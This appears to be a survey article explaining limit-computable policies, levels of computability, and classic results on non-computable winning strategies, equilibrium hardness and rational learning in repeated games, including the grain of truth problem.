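# Limit-computable policies in multi-agent environments, and how far optimal play can be computed

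## What it means to compute a strategy in the limit

A policy, or strategy, is a rule that determines how an agent acts after any course of events it may have seen. A policy is limit computable if some program outputs a sequence of guesses that converges to it, even if nothing shows when a guess is close. The notion comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by whether programs can solve them. It matters in games between reasoning agents because each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others. A program that looks for its best move by simulating an opponent that is also simulating it never arrives at a move.

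Much of the theory comes from a small group of researchers in general reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to collect reward while assuming very little about their surroundings. In 2015 members of the group introduced reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which may consult the same device. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used them in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* to prove that every computable game has limit-computable equilibrium policies. The strength of this result depends on exactly what its terms mean. Leike (2016) explained the terms most fully in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) later made several of them more precise in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

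### Games and policies

In each round, an agent chooses an action from a finite set and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's history is the record of its past actions and percepts. A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) that the agent takes action a after history h. The policy is deterministic ("pure" in game theory) if, after each history, it gives one action probability 1; otherwise it randomizes.

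A policy has to cover every history an agent could face. With two actions and two possible percepts, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories after ten rounds alone. Programs are finite texts, so there are only countably many of them, while the policies are uncountable. Wyeth and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions and sees nothing at all. Each of its deterministic policies is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, which encodes a real number. Almost all real numbers cannot be computed by any program, so the same is true of almost all policies. The interesting question is whether the good policies are among those that a program can compute.

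A multi-agent environment, or game, σ takes the history so far and the actions that all the agents choose simultaneously in the current round, and returns a percept to each agent, possibly at random. Each agent sees only its own actions and percepts, though a percept may include what the others did. This definition covers cooperative and competitive games with finitely many players, including small games repeated forever and single games that never end.

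Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which the difficulties of the subject appear. Two players play infinitely many rounds, and in each round both put down a penny, heads or tails. Player 1 wins the round if the pennies match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The winner gets reward 1 and the loser gets 0.

| Rewards (player 1, player 2) | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
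| Player 1: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose player 2 always plays heads. For player 1, the game and the opponent together then form an environment that gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This is player 1's subjective environment. In general, the subjective environment σᵢ of agent i combines the game with the policies of all the other agents and averages over whatever agent i does not see. This is an ordinary single-agent environment, a rule that gives the probability of each percept after each history and action, so every definition and theorem about single agents also applies to games.

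Wyeth and colleagues show that σᵢ does not depend on agent i's own policy. Leike wrote that it does, since the other agents react to what agent i does. But they react to agent i's actions, which are already an input to σᵢ. In the probability of a percept given agent i's history and present action, the probabilities with which agent i chose its actions appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. Agent i can therefore evaluate all its possible policies against the same σᵢ, provided that the others' policies stay fixed.

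### Values and equilibria

Comparing policies requires a single number for an endless stream of rewards. The usual device is discounting. The reward rₜ of round t gets a weight γₜ, the weights have a finite sum, and Γₜ stands for the sum of the weights from round t onwards. The value of a policy after a history h that leads up to round t is the expected weighted reward from there on, divided by the remaining weight:

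V(h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | h]

The division keeps every value between 0 and 1, so a value can be read as an average reward per round, with nearer rounds weighted more heavily. Under geometric discounting, γₜ = γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a constant below 1. The value of an action is then the average, over the percepts that may follow, of (1 − γ) times the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the resulting history. With γ = 0.9, the present round counts for one tenth of the total and all later rounds together count for nine tenths.

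The effective horizon is the number of rounds, counted from the present one, that hold all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight. When ε is small, rounds beyond the horizon matter little. With discount factor 0.9, the horizon for ε = 1% is 44 rounds at every point in the game, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. If round t instead has weight 1/t², the horizon for the same ε is roughly 99 times the number of rounds already played, so the agent looks further ahead as the game goes on.

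The horizon makes it possible for a program to approximate values. If an agent ignores everything after the 44th round, its estimate of a value is off by at most 0.01, and it only has to compute a finite sum. That sum may be enormous. With two actions and two percepts, there are 4⁴⁴ possible continuations, or about 3 × 10²⁶. But computability requires only that the program finish, however long it takes.

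The optimal value V* after a history is the highest value any policy can achieve from that point. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved that, with finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and summable weights, every environment has a deterministic policy that attains V*. In agent i's subjective environment, a policy that attains V* is a best response to the other agents, and one that falls short of it by less than ε is an ε-best response.

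An ε-best response can still give up a certain win in the current round. Suppose that player 2 in matching pennies is certain to play heads in this round and will toss a fair coin in every later round. Player 1's best move is heads, for a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If player 1 tosses a coin instead, the value is 0.5. Tossing the coin loses half a point on average in this round, but it is an ε-best response for every ε above 0.05.

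When every agent's policy is a best response to the others, the policies form a Nash equilibrium; when each is an ε-best response, they form an ε-Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose heads and tails with equal probability in every round. If player 1 were more likely to play heads, player 2's best response would be to always play tails, and then player 1 would do better to switch to tails. At the equilibrium, each player is indifferent between its two actions, so any policy is a best response. Player 1's own rewards therefore give it no reason to choose the probabilities that the equilibrium requires.

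A Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose one agent's policy is to ruin the game for everyone, itself included, if another agent makes a certain move. The threat deters the move, so the agent never has to carry it out, and including the threat doesn't reduce the policy's value in the equilibrium. Subgame perfection excludes such cases by requiring each agent's policy to be a best response after every possible history, including those that actual play never reaches.

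### Levels of computability

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, in finite time, whether an arbitrary program x halts. This halting problem is enough to separate the levels of computability used in this subject. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four levels, from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

A function f is computable in the strict sense if a program, given x, outputs f(x) exactly and stops. This definition suits whole numbers and yes-or-no answers. Probabilities are real numbers, most of which have no finite expression, so a weaker definition is more natural for them. A function f is estimable if some program φ(x, k) always halts and outputs a number within 1/k of f(x), where the user chooses k to set the precision.

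A function can be estimable, meaning that a program can approximate it to any desired precision, even if no program can compute it exactly. Let f(x) be ½ if program x never halts, and ½ + 2⁻ˢ if it halts at step s. This f is estimable because running x for m steps is enough to find f(x) to within 2⁻ᵐ. If x has halted by then, f(x) is known exactly, and if it has not, ½ is close enough. But a program that output f(x) exactly would solve the halting problem, and so would one that only decided whether f(x) equals ½. This matters in matching pennies because a player is indifferent only if the opponent's chance of heads is exactly ½, and an estimate, however precise, cannot establish that in general.

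The next notion is lower semicomputability, in which the outputs φ(x, k) rise towards f(x) as k grows, with no known bound on the remaining error. An example is the function f that is 1 if x halts and 0 if it does not. To approximate it, φ(x, k) runs x for k steps and outputs 1 if x has halted and 0 otherwise. These outputs never fall, and they eventually equal f(x). But f is not estimable, because an estimate within a third of f(x) would be enough to distinguish 0 from 1 and so decide whether x halts.

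A function f is limit computable if φ(x, k) converges to f(x) as k grows, even if the guesses approach from either side or move away from f(x) along the way. The same program is an example. It guesses "does not halt" and switches to "halts" if x halts, so it changes its guess at most once and is eventually right about every x. Once x halts, the answer is certain. If x runs forever, the guess is right from the first step, but nobody watching can ever be certain of it, since x might halt at the next step. Guessing whether exactly one of two programs halts may take two changes (from no to yes and back to no), and no fixed number of changes is enough for every limit-computable function. In general, a program also can't calculate how long to wait. If it could calculate when the guesses would be within 1/k of f(x), we could run φ up to that point and stop, which would make the function estimable.

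Wyeth and colleagues found the word "computable" ambiguous for real-valued functions, so they say "estimable" where Leike and colleagues say "computable". A "computable game" is normally one whose probabilities are estimable.

These levels belong to the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies questions by the form of their definitions. A Σ1 question has the form "Is there a k that meets a given condition?", where a program can check the condition for any given k. "Does x halt?" is Σ1 because it means "Is there a step k at which x has halted?" A Π2 question has the form "Is it true that for every m there is a k that meets such a condition?" The letter shows which phrase comes first (Σ for "there is", Π for "for every"), the number counts the alternating blocks of such phrases, and Δ marks questions that can be written in either form.

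| Level | What it amounts to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | a program decides the question | Does x halt within a million steps? |
| Σ1 | a program eventually confirms a "yes", but may never confirm a "no" | Does x halt? |
| Δ2 | a program's guesses converge to the answer | Does exactly one of x and y halt? |
| Π2 | for every m there is a k that a program can check | Does x halt on every input? |
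| Δ3 | guesses converge if each may use a halting oracle | Does exactly one of x and y halt on every input? |

For functions, Δ1 corresponds to estimable, Σ1 to lower semicomputable and Δ2 to limit computable. The most important boundary is just above Δ2. Limit-computable functions are the highest in this hierarchy that an ordinary program can approach. Even approximating anything beyond them requires some form of halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question about whether a program halts. Leike concludes from this that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, because an ideal that no program can approach is useless in practice. This is hard to dispute as a necessary condition, but it is a weak one because it doesn't limit how slowly a program may approach the ideal.

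### Programs that may never answer

A probabilistic program, which can toss fair coins as it runs, is a natural way to represent a randomized policy. It takes the history as input and outputs the next action. For the equilibrium policy in matching pennies, the program tosses one coin and outputs the result.

But a program may never output anything. For example, a program might toss a coin and output "heads" if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the program runs another program x and outputs "tails" only if x halts. The probability of "heads" is ½, and the probability of "tails" is ½ if x halts and 0 if it doesn't. If x never halts, the two probabilities sum to only ½. An assignment that allows such a shortfall is called a semimeasure. Formally, it gives each finite string of symbols a number that is at least the sum of the numbers for the string's one-symbol extensions. If each string's number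 equals that sum and the empty string gets 1, the semimeasure is a probability measure. Otherwise, any shortfall is the probability that the program outputs no further symbols.

The output probabilities of a program that tosses coins form a lower semicomputable semimeasure. To approximate the probability of a given symbol, one can run the program for k steps on every sequence of coin tosses and add up the probabilities of the sequences that have produced that symbol. The total never decreases as k grows. Wyeth and colleagues also prove the converse: given approximations from below to the probability of each next symbol, one can build a program that outputs symbols with those probabilities. Each time the approximation for a symbol rises, the program marks off an unused stretch of the line from 0 to 1, as long as the rise, and labels it with that symbol. It reads the coin tosses as the binary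 digits of a point on the line and outputs the label of the stretch that contains the point. If no stretch ever covers the point, the program runs forever.

Whether a program halts on every input is a Π2 question, and no program can list exactly those that do. A theory in which agents treat every program as a possible opponent therefore has no computable way to admit only the programs that always answer, and must allow for programs that give no answer on some inputs.

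The obvious repair is to rescale the probabilities by dividing each one by their total, so that they add up to 1. In the example, the rescaled chance of "heads" starts at 1 and drops to ½ if x halts. The numerator and denominator both rise as k grows, so the fraction can rise or fall. In general, rescaling therefore turns a lower semicomputable quantity into one that is only limit computable. Rescaling also fails for a program that never outputs anything, because the total is zero.

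### From guesses to moves

A policy π is limit computable if there is a program φ(history, action, k) whose output converges to π(action | history) as k grows. The output converges separately for each history, so it may settle after a few steps for one history but take more steps than anyone could ever run for another that is only one round longer.

An agent in a game has to move, so it must stop the computation at some k, rescale the guesses if they do not add up to 1, and act on them. It therefore plays the k-th guess instead of π. For any fixed k, that guess is a policy that a program can carry out in full, but it may differ greatly from π.

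Matching pennies shows the difference between computing a strategy in the limit and computing it within a number of steps fixed in advance. Suppose all programs are numbered, and player 2 plays heads in round t if program t halts and tails if it does not. Player 1's best response is to do the same, which wins every round and has value 1. This best response is limit computable because player 1 can run program t for k steps and choose heads if it has halted by then and tails otherwise, which is correct for all large enough k. Now suppose player 1 sets the number of steps by a computable rule, such as a billion in every round or 2ᵗ in round t. Under any such rule, player 1 loses infinitely many rounds, because if it lost only finitely many, the rule and a list of those rounds would together solve the halting problem. With discount factor 0.9, its value at the start of each losing round is at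 most 0.9, so its policy falls at least 0.1 short of a best response infinitely often.

The example of an opponent who plays the halting problem is artificial, but it shows in what sense researchers call φ an anytime algorithm. An anytime algorithm can be interrupted at any moment and still give a usable answer, as with a chess program that keeps its best move so far while it searches deeper. Leike and colleagues apply the term to limit-computable functions because one can stop φ at any k and read off a preliminary answer, which will be close to the correct one if the program has run for long enough. They add that we do not know how long that is. Users of practical anytime algorithms generally expect a longer run to give an answer at least as good. Limit computability does not guarantee this, so the guess after a million steps can be further from π than the guess after ten.

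## 1957 to 2009: games whose best play no program finds, or none finds quickly

The opponent who plays the halting problem is not a program, but a game made up entirely of programs can be just as hard. In 1957 Michael Rabin described a game with computable rules, three moves, no chance and no hidden information, in which one player has a winning strategy but no program can compute one. Researchers later found similar games among the standard examples of game theory.

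In some games no program gives the right move in every position, and in others a program exists but takes far too long. Sometimes the right move depends on whether two real numbers are exactly equal, which approximations cannot settle. Accepting an ε-best response removes this last difficulty, but not always the first two.

### Rabin's three-move game

Rabin's chapter, *Effective computability of winning strategies* (1957), relies on sets that a program can list but not decide. A program lists a set if it eventually prints every member and never prints anything else, though it may run forever. A listable set G is called simple if infinitely many numbers are missing from it, but no program can list an infinite set of missing numbers.

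Emil Post constructed the first simple sets in 1944, and a variant of his method produces one called G. It numbers all programs that print numbers, starting from 1, and runs them side by side. When program e first prints a number greater than 2ᵉ, that number is added to G. Every infinite list contains a number greater than 2ᵉ, so no infinite listable set lies entirely outside G. Yet G is sparse. It has at most nine members up to 1,024, because each program adds at most one number, and programs 10 and later add only numbers above 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

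Suppes (1958) set out the rules and the proof in a review of the chapter. Player I names a whole number i. Player II, knowing i, names j. Player I, knowing both, names k, and wins if the k-th number on the list of G is i + j. Otherwise player II wins. A program can check who won by generating the list up to its k-th entry.

Player II wins if i + j is missing from G, because then no k works. Player II can always choose such a j, since infinitely many numbers are missing from G and so some are at least as large as i. In the example above, if player I opens with 1,000, at least one of the ten numbers from 1,000 to 1,009 is missing, so at least one reply from 0 to 9 wins.

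But no program finds a winning reply to every opening. Suppose a program computed such a reply f(i) for each i. Another program could then print i + f(i) for every i. It would print infinitely many different numbers, because i + f(i) is at least i, and all of them would be missing from G. That contradicts the definition of a simple set. Player I has no winning strategy, computable or not, because player II has one.

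Player II's winning strategy is nevertheless limit computable. The guess at stage m is the least j for which i + j has not appeared in the first m steps of the list. If Player I opens with 1,000, the guess starts at 0 and increases whenever 1,000 plus the current guess appears on the list. It can change at most nine times before it settles on the least winning reply, but Player II can't tell when the last change has happened.

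To make a move, player II has to stop running the list at some point. Suppose it runs the list for a billion steps, does not see 1,000, and replies with 0. If 1,000 appears a billion steps later as the 40th entry, player I wins by running the list until then and naming k = 40. Any computable rule for how long to wait loses to infinitely many openings, just as any such rule fails infinitely often in matching pennies against the halting problem.

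Suppes also reports that if the two play repeatedly and player II always uses the same computable strategy, player I can discover a way to win after finitely many games. One method is to try every pair (i, k) in turn. Some opening must lead player II to a sum in G, so some pair wins, and player I can then repeat that pair forever.

Randomizing can help player II a great deal. Suppose that, after the opening 1,000, it draws j at random from 0 to 999,999. In the example, at most 19 of the possible sums are in G, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Player II therefore loses with a probability of at most 19 in a million. By widening the range, a program can bring its probability of winning as close to 1 as required, but it cannot guarantee a win. This depends on G having so few members. For some other simple sets, the numbers outside the set are so rare that every randomizing program loses almost surely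 to some opening.

### More moves, higher levels

Once players I and II have named i and j, whether some k wins is a Σ1 question. For any Σ1 question, a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Each further move can add another "there is" or "for every" to the question of who is winning, so longer games can require strategies from higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy.

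Blass (1972), in *Complexity of Winning Strategies*, determined how hard it can be to compute a winning strategy in games that have computable rules and always end, but may last arbitrarily long. One player always has a winning strategy in the hyperarithmetical hierarchy, which extends the arithmetical hierarchy beyond its finite levels. No fixed level of the hyperarithmetical hierarchy is enough for all such games, because for any set A in the hierarchy, Blass constructed a game in which every winning strategy can be used to decide membership in A.

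In that game, player I first names a number n, and player II answers whether n belongs to A. Each player must then list an endless descending sequence from an assigned set, under an ordering that allows such sequences. Blass chose the sets so that only player II's contains such a sequence if the answer is correct, and only player I's does if it is wrong. The first player to make an illegal entry loses. A winning strategy for player II must therefore answer correctly for every n. If A lies outside the arithmetical hierarchy, no winning strategy is limit computable, even with a halting oracle.

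Computable rules alone therefore do not guarantee that a limit-computable strategy is good enough. This problem does not arise in the games defined earlier, because each player has finitely many actions and discounting makes the distant future negligible.

### Computable opponents with no computable best response

Rabin's players choose from infinitely many numbers, while players in an infinitely repeated game may have only two actions each, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, both players do well if both cooperate, but each does better in any single round by defecting.

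| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1: defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Economists first modelled players of limited ability as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Nachbar and Zame explain in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) why this was unsatisfactory. Every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton, but finding it may take something more powerful than an automaton. An ordinary program can find it, so it was natural to allow players to be arbitrary programs. But this makes the problem worse, because Nachbar and Zame proved that in a large class of discounted repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some programs have no best response that any program can carry out.

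Vicki Knoblauch had published related results for the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1994, using the long-run average payoff instead of the discounted sum. According to Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (1994), she constructed two computable strategies. One has no best response of any kind, and the other has a best response but no computable one.

The first of these possibilities arises because payoffs are averaged over rounds. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, give a simple example, which can be put in terms of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 2 defects until player 1 first defects, say in round t, and afterwards defects in every (t + 1)-th round and cooperates in the others. After round t, player 1 does best to keep defecting, which gives an average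 payoff of (1 + 4t)/(t + 1). That is 2.5 if player 1 first defects in round 1 and 3.7 if it waits until round 9. Waiting one more round always improves the average, but never defecting yields 0, so player 1 has no best response. With discounted payoffs, a best response always exists.

Only the second possibility concerns computability, and it uses two sets of programs. Let A contain every program that outputs 0 when given its own number as input, and let B contain every program that outputs something else. Programs that never halt on their own number are in neither set. No program that always halts can answer 1 for every member of A and 0 for every member of B. If such a program q existed, we could run it on its own number. If it output 0, it would be in A and should have output 1. If it output 1, it would be in B and should have output 0.

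Dargaj and Simonsen build these sets into an ordinary equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 can start from the strategy of cooperating until player 1 defects and then defecting forever. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on become tests, in which player 1's move does not count as a defection. In round 2ᵗ, player 1 must cooperate if program t is in A and defect if it is in B. If it is in neither, either move is acceptable.

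Player 2 does not know the correct answers in advance. In each round, it runs the programs from earlier tests for a few more steps. If one of them halts and its output shows that player 1 answered wrongly, player 2 defects forever. Each check takes finite time, so player 2's strategy is computable.

Player 1 earns an average of 3 by passing every test and cooperating in all other rounds. The tests are too rare to affect the average, with only 19 in the first million rounds. No strategy does better, because any defection outside a test, or any wrong test answer that player 2 can detect, eventually leads to endless punishment and an average of at most 1.

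Suppose player 1's strategy is computable. If it never triggered the punishment, a program could simulate the game and read off player 1's move in round 2ᵗ for any t. By outputting 1 for cooperate and 0 for defect, the program would separate A from B, which no program can do. So every computable strategy eventually triggers the punishment and earns at most 1 per round on average, although 3 is available.

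This can happen even when the opponent is a fast program. Fortnow and Whang constructed an opponent for the Prisoner's Dilemma whose computing time per round grows only polynomially with the round number. It has a best response, but for every ε below 1, no computable strategy comes within ε of the best average payoff. This remains true even with a "grace period", in which player 1 is compared only with strategies that would have made the same moves for a given number of initial rounds, so bad luck at the start does not explain the loss.

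### Which games are affected

The obstacle arises only when player 2 can reward or punish player 1. Dargaj and Simonsen gave the exact condition for two-player games with average payoffs. Player 1 has a best one-round payoff against each action of player 2, and the smallest of these is player 1's minmax payoff. Player 2 has a computable strategy to which player 1 has a best response, but no computable best response, exactly when player 1's highest payoff in the table exceeds its minmax payoff. A program can check this by reading the payoff table once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1's highest payoff is 4 and its minmax payoff is 1, so the condition holds.

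In matching pennies, player 1 has a winning reply to each of player 2's moves, so player 1's highest payoff and minmax payoff are both 1. If player 2's strategy is computable, player 1 can simulate it to find the next move and match it.

Player 1 doesn't need to know which program it faces, as long as that program comes from a suitable list. Fortnow and Whang proved that a single computable strategy for matching pennies achieves the best possible average against every polynomial-time opponent. Such a strategy can go through a list of all these opponents and always predict the next move with the first one that fits the history so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates an entry, and the true opponent has a finite position on the list, so player 1 makes only finitely many mistakes. The method does not extend to all computable opponents, because no program can list exactly the programs that always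 produce a move.

A rational player could behave like Nachbar and Zame's opponents, which have no computable best response, because, as Dargaj and Simonsen note, these opponents are part of subgame-perfect equilibria. For average payoffs, Dargaj and Simonsen show that such an opponent can be part of a Nash equilibrium exactly when player 1 has at least two actions and some equilibrium gives player 1 more than its minmax payoff. In the test construction above, both players play best responses, but player 1's is not computable.

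These games also have equilibria in which both strategies are computable. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players who always defect are in equilibrium, as are two who each cooperate until the other defects. The theorems therefore rule out a program that is sure to play a best response to whatever other program it meets, but not programs that reach an equilibrium.

### Planning without seeing the state

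Even a single agent can face an undecidable problem. In a Markov decision process, the agent sees which of finitely many states the environment is in, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Programs solve such problems in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives only signals that may not reveal the state. Omid Madani and co-authors showed in 1999 and 2003 that planning for these processes is undecidable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) summarizes the contrast between the two kinds of process.

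A typical undecidable question is whether any plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. The number of states is finite, but plans can be arbitrarily long. If the agent observes nothing, a plan is a sequence of actions, and a program can calculate its probability of success. A program that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find one above the threshold if one exists, and will otherwise run forever. The question is therefore of the same type as "Does x halt?".

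With discounting, the effective horizon still lets a program compute the best achievable value to any precision. But it may remain undecidable whether the value lies strictly above a given threshold, since it might equal the threshold exactly. Without discounting, there may be no horizon at which the search can safely stop.

### Programs that exist but take too long

If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, a program can solve a partially observable problem by exhaustive search. The main difficulty is then the amount of computation, which grows further when several agents pursue a common goal but each receives its own signals. An agent's policy has to give an action for every sequence of signals it may have received. With two possible signals per round, a policy for ten moves has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 sequences. With two actions, each agent has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies.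 The agents have to choose their policies jointly, since the right action for one depends on what the others will do after signals it cannot see.

Daniel Bernstein and co-authors proved in 2002 that this decentralized planning problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with two agents. This class contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and "complete" means that the planning problem is among the hardest in the class. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and the proof of this does not rely on an unproved conjecture, as many hardness results do.

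A player in a repeated game may also need many rounds to learn about the opponent. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma until player 1 plays a particular sequence of moves, called a password here. After that, it cooperates for as long as player 1 defects. An automaton with 31 states can require a password of 30 moves. For any strategy of player 1, some such password will not occur in its first 2³⁰ (over a billion) moves. Player 1 earns at most 1 per round until it plays the password, and could earn 4 per round afterward. Passwords are useless in matching pennies because player 2 has no rewards to withhold, and a polynomial-time strategy learns to win against any automaton in a polynomial number of rounds.

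Equilibria can be hard to find even in a finite game played only once, with no long histories or hidden programs. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomize, but his proof gives no efficient way to find one. For two players with rational payoffs, a program can try every pair of action sets, one for each player, and check whether some equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly those actions. If each player has 30 actions, there are about 10¹⁸ pairs to check.

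Theorists describe the difficulty of this problem with the class PPAD, which consists of search problems that must have a solution for a particular reason. A network of 2ⁿ points illustrates the reason. Each point has at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out, and a short program computes the arrows at any given point. One point has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a line. Because the network is finite and lines never merge, this line must have an end. The task is to find that end or any other end of a line. Following the arrows always works, but with n = 100 it might take around 10³⁰ steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every such network.

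Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to two-player games. Their proofs translate a network into a game whose equilibrium probabilities carry out arithmetic, so that anyone who finds an equilibrium can read off the end of a line in the network. With three or more players, the probabilities may be irrational even when all payoffs are whole numbers, so for those games the theorem concerns approximate equilibria. The problem is also in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete. Most researchers expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this.

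Repeating a game forever does not generally make an equilibrium easy to find. For three or more players, finding even an approximate equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game is as hard as finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game with one fewer player. A theorem that an equilibrium is computable, or limit computable, therefore does not show that anyone could find it in a useful amount of time.

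### When two payoffs may be equal

The one-shot games so far have had payoffs that a program can read exactly. If the payoffs are real numbers, a program may be able to get only approximations, though as precise as it requests. In that case, no program can find an exact equilibrium for every game, however long it runs.

A game with one player and two actions is enough to show this. The action "right" pays 0 and the action "left" pays x. An equilibrium is a best choice, so the probability p of "left" must be 1 if x is positive and 0 if x is negative, while any p is correct if x is 0. Suppose a program could estimate a correct p to any precision, for every x. When it is run to estimate p to within a quarter, it requests approximations of x and receives 0 each time. It must give its estimate after finitely many requests, when the approximations show only that x lies between, say, −1/1,000 and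 1/1,000. Its estimate is therefore the same whether x is 1/1,000, which requires p to be 1, or −1/1,000, which requires p to be 0. No estimate is within a quarter of both 1 and 0, so the program is wrong in at least one case.

For any particular x, "always left" or "always right" is an optimal strategy, and both are trivially computable. But no program can choose correctly between them for every x. The general reason, given by Leike and Hutter, is that if two quantities are estimable, the claim that one exceeds the other is Σ1, so a program may never determine that the claim is false.

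A limit-computable strategy overcomes this. The program guesses "right" until its approximations prove that x is positive, and then switches to "left". It changes its guess at most once and always ends with a best action. An ε-best response is easier still, because the program only has to approximate x to within ε and choose "left" if the approximation is positive. If the resulting choice is wrong, x is so close to 0 that the mistake lowers the payoff by less than ε.

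Nachbar and Zame's result for discounted games involves the same obstacle. If the opponent is a program and the discount factor is fixed and computable, player 1 can estimate the value of each action to any precision, but when two actions are equally good, the comparison never ends. If player 1 stops at a chosen precision and picks an action, it may pick the worse one when the difference is too small for the estimates to show, but it can make this loss as small as it likes by choosing a finer precision. Player 1 can therefore always compute an ε-best response to a fixed program in a discounted game. But against Dargaj and Simonsen's test-setting opponent, with payoffs averaged over an endless game, every computable strategy loses at least two thirds of what it could have earned.

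## 1993 to 2005: rational players who learn, and theorems against their predicting each other

A player can compute an ε-best response to an opponent whose program it knows, but players seldom know each other's programs. Game theorists usually answer that players who meet often enough should learn to predict each other, and that if each plays a best response to an accurate prediction, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Between 1993 and 2005, economists examined when this argument is valid. They mostly assumed that players had unlimited reasoning power, yet the argument still failed in some of the simplest games.

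### When learning leads to equilibrium

In the standard model, a player's prior belief assigns a probability, or weight, to each strategy the opponent might be using. After every round, the player updates these weights by Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of strategies that made the observed move likely and lowers the weight of the others. The player always acts optimally given its current belief.

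Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave conditions under which rational players who learn end up close to equilibrium. Finitely many players repeat the same finite game forever and discount future payoffs. Each knows its own payoffs but need not know anyone else's, sees all actions after every round, and believes that the others chose their strategies independently of one another. The last condition, absolute continuity, is that every player's belief gives positive probability to any set of infinite courses of play that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies. The simplest way to meet this condition is for each belief to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive weight, however small, to the others' actual strategies.

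Under these conditions, for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which play stays within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. "Within ε" means that future events, however distant, have nearly the same probabilities under both.

The proof relies on a property called merging, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins established in 1962. Suppose player 2's strategy is deterministic and player 1's prior gives it a weight of 1/1,000. Each time player 2 makes a move that player 1 thought had a chance of at most ½, Bayes' rule at least doubles the weight of the true strategy. This can happen at most nine times, because a tenth doubling would take the weight above 1. If player 2 randomizes, let P be the true probability of the history so far and Q the probability player 1 gave it in advance. Q is at least P/1,000, and the ratio Q/P converges with probability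 1. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, the probabilities player 1 gives to whatever comes next must be close to the true ones.

Absolute continuity requires more than accurate forecasts of the next move. Suppose player 2 plays heads with probability 0.3 in every round, and player 1 knows that this probability is constant but has a uniform prior over its value. Player 1's forecast converges to 0.3. But absolute continuity fails, because the event that the share of heads tends to 0.3 has probability 1 under player 2's strategy and probability 0 under player 1's belief.

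The players' strategies also need not be an equilibrium even when their forecasts of play are accurate, because player 1 may be wrong about how player 2 would react to moves that player 1 never makes. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that each player believes the other always defects, so both always defect. Player 2's strategy might in fact be to defect until player 1 cooperates, then cooperate forever. Player 1 would gain a great deal by cooperating once, but never finds out. Kalai and Lehrer therefore replace player 2's reactions to untried moves with the reactions that player 1 expects. In the example, this gives both players strategies that defect whatever happens, and these form an equilibrium with the same play. The theorem therefore shows only that the course of play is close to that of an equilibrium, and the players' actual strategies may differ from the equilibrium ones.

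### The grain of truth problem

The theorem requires beliefs that are hard to find. Player 1's belief has to give weight to player 2's strategy. That strategy is a best response to player 2's belief about player 1, which has to give weight to player 1's best response. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies such that the players' priors give weight to every strategy in the class and each player's best response to its prior is also in the class. Wyeth and colleagues state the problem for a class of policies together with a class of games, and their basic version requires only absolute continuity.

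A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium solves the problem trivially, since it leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but no prior lets a player learn them all. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives a short proof for opponents with two actions. Any prior yields a forecast of player 2's next move after each history. If player 2 always makes a move to which the forecast gives a probability of at most ½, the forecast is wrong by at least ½ in every round.

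Kalai and Lehrer discussed a class between these extremes for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let πₜ be the strategy that cooperates for t rounds, or until the opponent defects if that happens sooner, and then defects forever. π₀ always defects, and π∞ defects only after the opponent has.

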